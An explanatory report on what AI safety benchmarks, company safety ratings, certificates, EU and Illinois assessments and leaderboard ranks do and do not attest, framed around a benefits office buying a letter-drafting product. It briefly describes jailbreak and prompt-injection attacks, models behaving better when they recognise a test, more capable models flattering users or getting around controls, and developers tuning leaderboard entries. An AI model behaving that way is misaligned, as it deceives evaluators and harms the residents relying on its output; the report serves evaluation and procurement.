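In an earlier paper, *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether more capable models simply score higher on safety benchmarks. They combined results from 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each of 26 chat models, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

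| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgment | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | Social bias | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attack | −0.31 |
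| BBQ, questions without enough information | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy test | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as well as an ordinary capability test does. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

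A safety score can therefore rise merely because the model became more capable. Suppose a developer trains a larger model on more text and changes nothing about how it handles harmful requests. The new model has learned more facts, so it repeats fewer misconceptions and scores higher on TruthfulQA. It also makes fewer reading comprehension errors. If its BBQ accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, its HELM Safety average rises by 0.03, even if it is just as likely as before to help a fraudster. The developer could truthfully report its highest scores yet on both safety measures.

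Some of this improvement is real, because a resident who gets a correct answer is better off, whatever made the answer correct. But the higher score is not evidence about other dangers, some of which grow with capability. By this study's measures, more capable models were more likely to flatter users and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

A correlation between capability and safety scores across released models can't show that capability caused the better safety scores, because more capable models also tend to be newer and their developers may have given them more safety training. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

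Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ's accuracy score also behaved like a reasoning test, which supports part of the finding. In their comparison, safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite another 2026 study in which results on one safety benchmark barely predicted results on another. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behaviour under attack and company governance separately, without a combined safety score.

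### What the tests miss

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. In 68% of them, each test consists of one prompt and one answer. Real conversations go on for longer. A resident may reveal only in a fourth message that an abusive partner reads their mail, and an attacker can reword a request that fails.

Persistence can make attacks much more effective. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval refined its attack prompts automatically, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Attacks can also change how models rank. In Kaiyom and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on ordinary HarmBench prompts (0.91 to 0.85) but lower when an automatically generated attack was added to the prompts (0.63 to 0.77).

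Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good on the AILuminate safety benchmark in normal use, but safety dropped for every model tested with jailbreaks. In its draft jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons tests open-weight models and withholds their names, so a buyer can't look up a product's result.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of benchmarks rely on simple pass or fail rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity. They suggest at least multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hateful ones. Weighting these rates by how common such requests are in a collection of real conversations gives about 11 self-harm failures and 69 hateful-content failures per million queries. A buyer still can't tell from these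 figures which problem to fix first, because one bad answer about suicide may do more harm than six hateful ones.

A model that refuses everything would do extremely well on many of these tests. AILuminate's formula would rate it Excellent because it would never violate the standard, yet it would be useless to the benefits office. MLCommons discourages such tricks and may exclude developers who use them. HELM Safety partly protects against them, since refusing would lower a model's scores on BBQ and on XSTest's harmless prompts, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process on a computer. But measures of excessive refusal also depend on the test protocol, as other safety scores do. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which one model's refusal rate varied from 13% to 58% depending on the benchmark.

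A small test will usually miss a rare harm. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 requests of some kind. A test with 100 such prompts would find nothing 99% of the time, one with 1,000 would find nothing about 90% of the time, and one with 12,000 would still find nothing 30% of the time. Even a low failure rate can cost a busy service money. Yu and colleagues made a rough estimate for a platform that handles 3.6 million queries a year with a model that fails 0.6% of copyright tests. After allowing for how rare such requests and lawsuits are, they put the expected liability at around $10,000 a year.

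Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Some of the studies that Ulurmak and Kurban survey look for this by comparing a model's behaviour in monitored and unmonitored conditions.

### Why run them anyway

Safety benchmarks are good at catching gross failures. When HELM Safety launched, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo agreed to write an email persuading strangers to send the user money, with a caveat that it might be unethical. This was one of the blunt requests in SimpleSafetyTests. Because the test is so easy, failing it is strong evidence of a problem and passing it is weak evidence of safety. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety can help people find ways in which a model is unsafe, but can't designate a model as safe.

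A shared protocol is also much better than letting every developer choose its own, which would let it pick the few benchmarks on which its model does well. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers and others had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models by March 2024. HELM Safety put every model through the same five tests with the same judges. The crossed experiment suggests that large differences found this way usually remain when the judge changes, but small ones in the middle of the table often don't.

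Hiding the prompts makes it harder to train a model for the test, as with unpublished capability tests. AILuminate also has reserve prompts, which MLCommons can rotate into the official set to look for signs of such training. The prompts are not completely secret, because testing a closed model over the internet usually means sending them to its developer.

### Questions to ask about a safety score

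A vendor who quotes a safety score should be able to answer most of these:

- What counts as a failure? The judge's instructions help, but a handful of answers that passed and failed will often be more revealing.
- Is the tested system the one for sale? MLCommons' rules treat a tested system with a new system prompt (its standing instructions) as untested. This would apply to the benefits office's product if the vendor added the city's instructions after the test.
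- How many prompts dealt with the harm that matters here, and how many did the system fail? An overall grade can hide a bad result in one category.
- How often did the system refuse harmless requests? For the benefits office, these should include letters that mention violence, illness or suicide.
- What happened under attack, and how many attempts did the attacker get?
- Does the lead over a rival hold up with another judge or benchmark? If nobody has checked, a small lead shouldn't decide a purchase.
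- How closely does the score follow general capability? Ren and colleagues want makers of new safety benchmarks to publish this correlation.
- Which version of the benchmark produced the score, and when? MLCommons requires developers to label results from retired versions as obsolete and unfit for safety decisions.

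## What company safety ratings, certificates and audits attest

A vendor may also offer evidence about the organisations behind a product, such as a grade for the company that developed the model, a certificate for the vendor's management, or an auditor's report. This evidence can cover things that test prompts would not reveal, including whether staff can report a danger without fear of punishment and who can stop a release. Most of it is not about the product, though, and even a product certificate covers less than a buyer might assume.

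### Two ratings of AI developers

For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in each domain against absolute standards, with discretion over the weights. The institute then averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. The table gives the overall results and those for four of the six domains, taken from the institute's scorecard.

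| Company | Score | Overall grade | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | F | F |
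| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic a B- by 0.04.

The companies' ranking depends on how much weight each domain gets. Meta came fourth overall, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both did better on current harms, so a buyer who cares mostly about how a company's products affect people today would rank Meta below both. Existential safety, which eWeek describes as work on preventing loss of control over increasingly capable AI, lowers every company's average. A reader who thinks this loss of control is unlikely may find the overall grades too harsh. The institute publishes the domain grades, so readers can apply their own weights. Each reviewer's grades are confidential, however, and outsiders cannot see how much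 the seven reviewers disagreed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates only companies' published policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

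The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard isn't the only reason for the low scores.

The weights also affect the order here. Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total score, and without it OpenAI would lead with 33% to Anthropic's 29%, while G42, an Abu Dhabi company, would fall from third place to fifth. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses, so readers have some reason to check G42's result. They can do so because Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

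A more serious criticism is that the study relies entirely on the frameworks, so a careless company with a well-written policy will outscore a careful one that publishes little. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, which describes a model and its test results, although its framework had committed the company to sharing results. The criteria also reward having a process regardless of its quality, so a company can earn credit for a danger threshold set far too high.

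Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but reply that frameworks exist so that outsiders can hold companies to account, and that undisclosed practices can't serve that purpose. This is a good answer for a regulator, who needs a written commitment to enforce, but less helpful to a buyer, who wants to know what the company actually does.

The Future of Life Institute's wider evidence, including its survey of the companies, partly fills this gap and produces a different ranking. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the institute's index. In the framework study it is one point behind, because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording.

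Policy ratings can also go out of date quickly. The framework study scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced the following February. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a durable alternative.

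The benefits office can't learn from either rating whether its letters will be safe. Anthropic's C+ is the same whether a product uses Fable or Mythos, although the two have different safeguards. The grade doesn't apply to the vendor that built the letter-drafting product on the model. If the grade is poor, the office could reasonably ask the vendor why it chose that developer, but that wouldn't test the product.

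### How a company gets a certificate

A vendor may itself be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. These are the policies, roles and procedures with which an organisation governs its use or development of AI. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* describes how one certification company audits against the standard.

The vendor and LRQA first agree on the scope, the part of the business that the certificate will cover. If the scope is the vendor's recruitment software, the certificate is irrelevant to the benefits office, even though the vendor can truthfully call itself certified.

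The assessor needs to be competent and independent. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a separate standard that sets rules on both for bodies that certify AI management systems. Vetting is also starting for other kinds of AI assessors. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that in August the accreditation body CREST began vetting firms that test the security of AI systems, because buyers had no recognised way to judge the testers' expertise.

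LRQA collects evidence in two visits. The first usually lasts two days. The auditors check that the required documents exist, that the chosen controls address the risks the vendor has identified, and that senior management is committed. On the second visit, they check whether staff follow the procedures. By then the vendor must have carried out at least one internal audit and one management review.

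The auditors grade each problem they find. A major nonconformity, such as a missing part of the management system, delays approval until a follow-up audit. A minor one requires a plan to fix it. The audit team can only recommend approval, and LRQA has someone else review the case before it issues a certificate.

After that, LRQA normally visits every six months. If it finds a major nonconformity, it returns within about three months to check whether the vendor has fixed it. This return visit is the first step towards suspending or withdrawing the certificate. Every three years, the vendor must repeat something close to the second stage.

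LRQA warns that its auditors work from samples and may miss problems. For example, if a vendor has 400 project files, 20 of them lack a risk assessment, and the auditors look at 20 files at random, there is about a 35% chance that they will see none of the faulty ones.

### Certifying the organisation or the product

A management-system certificate does not cover the vendor's products. UL Solutions, another large certification company, states in its *Service Terms* (2026) that it will not certify any product, application or output under ISO/IEC 42001, and that the certificate does not guarantee the "safety, legality, or performance of any specific AI system". Customers may not imply otherwise in their advertising. A vendor could hold the certificate and still sell a product that invents deadlines, as long as it has procedures for handling such errors and follows them.

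Those procedures are still useful. An office that discovers a series of incorrect letters will be better off with a vendor that keeps records of its data and model changes, knows who is responsible, and has practised handling complaints.

AIUC-1, a private scheme for AI agents, comes closer to certifying a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and policies, helps the vendor close them, and then attacks the agent in realistic tests. The tests check for made-up answers, data leaks, unsafe tool use and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An accredited auditor then examines the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first such auditor,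 so he has a commercial interest in the scheme.

These tests are much more relevant to the benefits office than an audit of the vendor's management, because someone could hide an instruction in a resident's letter. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* markets the certificate as a way for companies to show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". This is a much stronger claim than UL allows its customers to make about ISO/IEC 42001.

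Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit for audit. The vendor can also satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions the audit covered, and to check whether the vendor also holds ISO/IEC 42001, because AIUC-1 doesn't certify how the vendor manages the agent. Neither certificate would normally cover this city's rulebook, so neither can show how often the letters state the right entitlement.

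### Conformity assessment in the EU

Companies choose whether to seek these certificates, but the EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk. The assessment is a procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it.

In most cases, the provider checks its own system. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For all of them except biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", with no outside assessor. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies its design and development process.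 This procedure would probably cover a product that helped a European office decide who qualifies for a benefit. The office would be relying on the vendor's assessment of its own work, although a false assessment could have legal consequences.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. A provider that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards can either check its own system or use a notified body. Other providers must use a notified body, as must all providers if the standards don't exist yet and the Commission has issued no substitute. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the provider follows the procedure in those laws. The Commission can later extend the use of notified bodies to other Annex III systems.

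These rules don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also amended Article 43. The European Commission's page still shows the earlier text, so a provider should check it against the new law.

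The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, attributes the postponement of the rules on high-risk systems to late technical standards and delays in setting up assessment systems in the member states. Until the new dates, a vendor without a conformity assessment isn't breaking those rules. If a vendor advertises its product as "AI Act compliant", a buyer should ask which requirements it means and who checked the product against them.

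### Annual audits in Illinois

From January 1, 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and pay for an independent audit every year. These developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. DLA Piper (2026) called the act the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

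The auditor must have access to all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies. The auditor must state in its report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

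The state also receives the redacted copy. According to DLA Piper, no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, although the company must keep the report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The public and the state will therefore have to trust the auditor about whatever the company redacts.

The auditor judges whether a company complied with its own framework, and a company can comply while releasing a dangerous model. Suppose two companies each have a model that helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure in 20% of attempts. Company A's framework forbids release above 5%, and company B's forbids it above 50%. Both release their models without further safeguards. Company A has broken its own rule and should get a bad report, while company B can get a good one, even though the models are equally dangerous and only company A set a sensible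 limit. The Illinois law requires a company to describe how it sets such thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be.

Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic promised in its May 2025 policy to have a third-party review about once a year, but limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Seven of the 12 companies in their study scored 0% on internal audit.

A compliance audit is still useful because it addresses the main weakness of ratings based on documents. An auditor with access to a company's records could notice that it had skipped a promised test or released a model without the required report. Combined with a careful reading of the framework, the audit would give a regulator reasonable evidence of what the company does. But someone has to connect that evidence to an actual use before concluding that a model is safe.

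### Safety cases

Stelling and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For the most advanced models, developers typically argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

The same method works for a modest product. The benefits office might want to establish that fewer than 2 in 1,000 residents will receive a letter with a wrong deadline. Its argument could have three premises:

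1. The product gets the deadline wrong in 2% of drafts. In a trial, the office found 20 such errors in 1,000 drafts.
2. Caseworkers catch 95% of these errors. The office planted 100 wrong deadlines among ordinary drafts, and caseworkers caught 95.
3. No letter goes out without a caseworker's approval. The office has tested the software's settings and found no way around them.

If all three are true, the share of letters with a wrong deadline is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, and the claim holds.

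The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of how many errors the caseworkers catch. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% level, the true error rate in drafts could be as high as about 3.1%, which would give 1.5 wrong letters per 1,000 and still satisfy the claim. But the caseworkers' true catch rate could be as low as 89%, which would give 2.2 per 1,000 and not satisfy it. The office would therefore learn more by planting more errors to test the caseworkers than by running a larger trial of the product.

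A capability score supports the first premise, but only loosely. If the model does well on tests with long documents, the office has some reason to expect it to cope with unusual letters that didn't come up in the trial. The score is no evidence about the caseworkers or the software's settings. A capability result can be the main evidence, however, in an argument that a model cannot do something dangerous. If the argument relies on controls instead, a higher score makes the case harder to make, because a more capable model may be better at getting around them.

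A better model can invalidate an argument that held for the old one. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate in drafts from 2% to 1%. Caseworkers see fewer errors, so they pay less attention and catch only 75% of them. The result is 0.01 × 0.25, or 2.5 wrong letters per 1,000, more than with the old model.

### When the model changes

The upgrade raises a problem for every kind of certificate and audit, because developers and vendors change models often and somebody has to decide which changes matter. The schemes assign that decision to different people.

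| Scheme | What prompts a new check | Who decides whether a change matters |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, under UL's terms | Any change that could affect conformity, which the customer must report before deployment | UL |
| AIUC-1 | The calendar, with technical retests every quarter and an audit every year | AIUC and the auditor, at the next test |
| EU conformity assessment by internal control | A "substantial modification" | The provider, in the first instance |
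| Illinois Act | A new or "substantially modified" model, which needs a new public report, and the yearly audit | The developer, under a rule in its own framework |

UL Solutions has the broadest list of changes that customers must report, including changes to models, parameters, data, intended purpose and important suppliers. A customer that fails to report such a change loses its certificate. If the customer does report it, UL may decide that no further assessment is needed to keep the certificate. LRQA asks for a formal request when the scope changes significantly, and its example is a change in headcount.

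A management-system certificate can reasonably remain valid when a vendor switches to a new model, because it never depended on how the old one behaved. If the vendor followed its procedures when it switched, its management still conforms to the standard. The more information a certificate gives a buyer about a product's behaviour, the sooner an update can make it out of date, so certificates based on tests of the product are much more vulnerable to updates.

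AIUC-1 deals with this through quarterly retests. But if a vendor changes its model every two months, those retests will cover at most four of the six versions it uses in a year. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results.

Under the EU rules, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exception is reasonable because reassessing the system after every small adjustment would be impossible, but it gives providers a reason to describe their planned changes broadly. If a notified body was involved, it also reviews certain changes under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, which sets out a procedure for intended changes to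 the quality management system the body approved or to the list of AI systems that system covers. With internal control, no outsider is involved at this point, so if a provider wrongly treats a major update as minor, the error may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

All these rules assume that the vendor knows about the change. DeepSeek has sold more than one release under the name V4 Pro, and a vendor that reaches a model over the internet may not notice when the developer replaces it. The vendor then can't report the change to its certifier for assessment. A vendor may also consider its own changes, such as an edit to the product's standing instructions, too small to report.

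No scheme in the table has a numerical test for how much a model's behaviour must change before the old evidence no longer applies. With a safety case, the office can at least check which premises the update affects. If the update brought in a new model, the office would have to repeat the trial of drafts and the test with planted errors, but the evidence that no letter can skip approval would still stand if the vendor hadn't changed that part of the software.

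### When the assessed company pays

In most of these arrangements, the company being assessed pays the assessor. UL's customers pay for the first assessment and again for each round of surveillance, and a certifier that often refuses certificates may lose business to one that doesn't. If a UL certificate turns out to be wrong, UL's terms limit its liability to the fees and expenses the customer paid. A strict certifier may gain from its reputation, but only if buyers know which certifiers are strict.

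AIUC writes the AIUC-1 framework, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents that pass. The vendor picks its auditor. Zeltser cites another commentator, Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when debt issuers paid the agencies that rated their debt, and the ratings were often too generous.

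AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This is a real incentive that most certifiers lack. However, an insurer makes money when premiums exceed claims, which doesn't require claims to be rare. If an agent has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million claim, the expected loss is $20,000, and a $30,000 premium makes the agent profitable to insure. The people it could harm might well consider a 1% chance unacceptable. Some harms may also never lead to a claim. A resident who misses a payment because a letter gave the wrong deadline may not know that an AI system drafted it.

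Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff. The audit provisions don't limit how many years in a row a company can hire the same firm, so an auditor may still want to please a client to win next year's contract.

Under EU rules, a provider can choose its notified body but has to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another one, which makes it harder to try several and keep the most lenient. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the place of the notified body, so the provider can't choose its assessor.

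## How a public ranking comes to be taken for an endorsement

A vendor has to pay for a certificate but can quote a good ranking for free. The benefits office might read in a proposal that a product runs on a "top-rated" or "government-tested" model and assume that somebody has approved it. Usually a tester measured something about the model without approving it, and each person who repeated the result left out a little of what the tester wrote.

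CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 can illustrate this. The first row of the table gives CAISI's actual finding, and the other rows are invented.

| Step | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged result | At its release, GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable" model with open weights, with mixed results on safeguards and security | Nothing yet |
| Single rank | GLM-5.2 is the number one open-weight model | The doubt, the date and the results on safeguards |
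| Headline | US government ranks GLM-5.2 first | The closed models that scored higher |
| Vendor's claim | Our assistant has the US government's top rating | The fact that CAISI tested the model and not the assistant |
| Line in a tender | The product must use a government-rated model | What the government measured, and whether the result was good |

Each version is fairly close to the one before it, but the vendor's claim is false. The requirement in the tender is useless because a model that did badly in a government test would also meet it.

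### A test score in Virginia law

NIST tests companies' face recognition algorithms, and its rules forbid customers of its calibration and test services to present a result as approval. The rules, in eCFR's *Use of results or reports*, state that "NIST does not approve, recommend, or endorse any proprietary product". A result applies only to the particular item tested, at the time of the test.

Companies advertise their results anyway, often by picking a flattering category. Biometric Update's *Trueface among Western facial recognition accuracy leaders* reports one vendor's claim to rank third among Western firms in two categories, visa kiosks and profile mugshots. That ranking excludes all non-Western firms and every other category.

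In 2022, Virginia made a NIST score a condition of approving facial recognition technology for police use. It was the first state to require a NIST evaluation, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* required at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant NIST datasets, and minimal variation between demographic groups.

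The state's purchasing division then published a list of "approved" algorithms. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) adds that listing is not an endorsement, and tells police to check that the algorithm they use is the one that met the accuracy threshold. An algorithm could meet that threshold on NIST's identification test, which searches a database for a face, or on its verification test, which checks whether two photos show the same person. Police looking for an unknown suspect need identification, but an algorithm could qualify on the verification test alone.

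Later summaries made the requirement sound stronger. VPM News told viewers that software must "receive" a 98% accuracy rate from NIST, as if NIST awarded it. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services described the threshold as 98% "across all demographic groups", but the law did not require 98% for each group.

The 98% score also measures less than it seems to. Gerchick and Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union, a critic of police face recognition, point out that a search counts as successful if the right person appears anywhere in the results. The true positive rate also excludes searches for people who aren't in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, 600 of them for people in the database. At 98%, the right person appears in the results of 588 searches. If the system wrongly returns someone in 5% of the other 400, police get 20 false leads. If it does so in 15%,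 they get 60, but the score is still 98%. Gerchick and Cagle cite an algorithm that scored above 98% in some NIST tests but in others had a false positive rate more than three times as high for Black men as for white men.

Besides requiring a minimum score, Virginia's law limited what police could use the technology for and barred them from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. A legislature may reasonably set a minimum score as one condition among several, but problems arise when people remember only the score. The law expired on July 1, 2026, and campus police now need express statutory authorisation to buy or use the technology.

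### "American AI dominates"

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the findings separately. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. CAISI concluded that such shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

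In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The findings support a harsh judgment of those DeepSeek models, particularly on security. But DeepSeek was the only foreign developer in the comparison, so the results are not evidence about others, such as the French company Mistral. The comparison included only four American models, from two companies, and they still responded to about one malicious request in 12. A buyer who took Lutnick's statement as approval of American models in general would be assuming that untested models perform like those four.

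Under NIST's rules, it is in the national interest for NIST to stay impartial about commercial products. That is hard to reconcile with an announcement in which the secretary who oversees NIST also promises continued American leadership in AI. The measurements may still be sound, but readers should take them from the findings, not from the secretary's quote.

### What official testers say their tests are for

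The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, said in a description of its methods that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". It also said that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for companies' decisions to release models. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and added, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model."

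The institute's reason was scientific as well as legal. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the science was too new for independent tests to show with confidence that a system is safe. It said such tests could still check companies' claims, help developers improve their safeguards and warn governments about new risks.

Other organizations can repeat these caveats accurately. techUK (2024), a trade association whose members might have liked a government stamp of approval, told its readers that the evaluations would not label systems as safe or unsafe.

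A system that has been tested also hasn't necessarily passed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, and that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That is a real improvement, but it would be misleading to call the newer models 40 times safer, since an attacker who once needed 10 minutes would now need less than a working day.

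A new American programme may soon face the same problem. In August 2026, the White House finalised a plan for voluntary cybersecurity assessments of advanced models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) notes that the executive order behind the plan creates no licence or legal condition for release, but predicts that banks could treat an assessment much like a "seal of inspection". The order calls for a classified benchmark, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had not published the framework. A bank could therefore learn that a model had been assessed but be unable to find out what the assessment involved.

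### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

A ranking can also mislead when the ranked model differs from the one buyers can get. LMArena ranks chat models by public vote. Visitors type a prompt and choose the better of two unnamed models' answers, and LMArena converts the votes into ratings.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model second on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta's announcement mentioned that the rating belonged to an experimental chat version. The version people could download came 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to voters, and promised to update its policies.

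Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went beyond one model. A few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models LMArena also ranked.

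Picking the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a rating with a standard error of 6 points. The highest rating will on average be about two standard errors, or 12 points, too high. A 12-point lead means winning about 52% of votes on the usual Elo scale. No user would notice that difference, but it could lift a model several places if the leaders are close together. The advantage from luck fades as new votes come in. But if the versions differ in quality, the developer can pick the one that voters like most, and that advantage lasts.

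LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It invited all developers to submit more models, and argued that nobody was treated unfairly if one developer chose to run more tests than another. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models, because the public couldn't try them. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a high rank came from one attempt or 27.

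Both disputes are in the past, and LMArena is now called Arena. Under its revised 2025 policy, the public leaderboard is for models that people can use, but developers may still test unreleased ones privately under anonymous names. A buyer relying on an Arena rank should check the current policy and the exact name of the listed version. Even then, the votes show only which answers people preferred, so a buyer can't tell from them whether a letter from the benefits office would state the right deadline.

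### Why a rank sounds like approval

A single score is easier to use than a profile of several results. A committee comparing a dozen proposals can sort them by rank in a minute, whereas CAISI's four kinds of result for GLM-5.2 have no obvious order. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the benchmark score as the number that companies put in press releases and people cite in regulatory filings.

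Official testers also lend their authority to the result. Readers rightly trust a government laboratory's measurements more than a vendor's, because the laboratory has no product to sell. But they can easily extend that trust to a conclusion the laboratory never reached, and a vendor can encourage this just by mentioning the laboratory's name.

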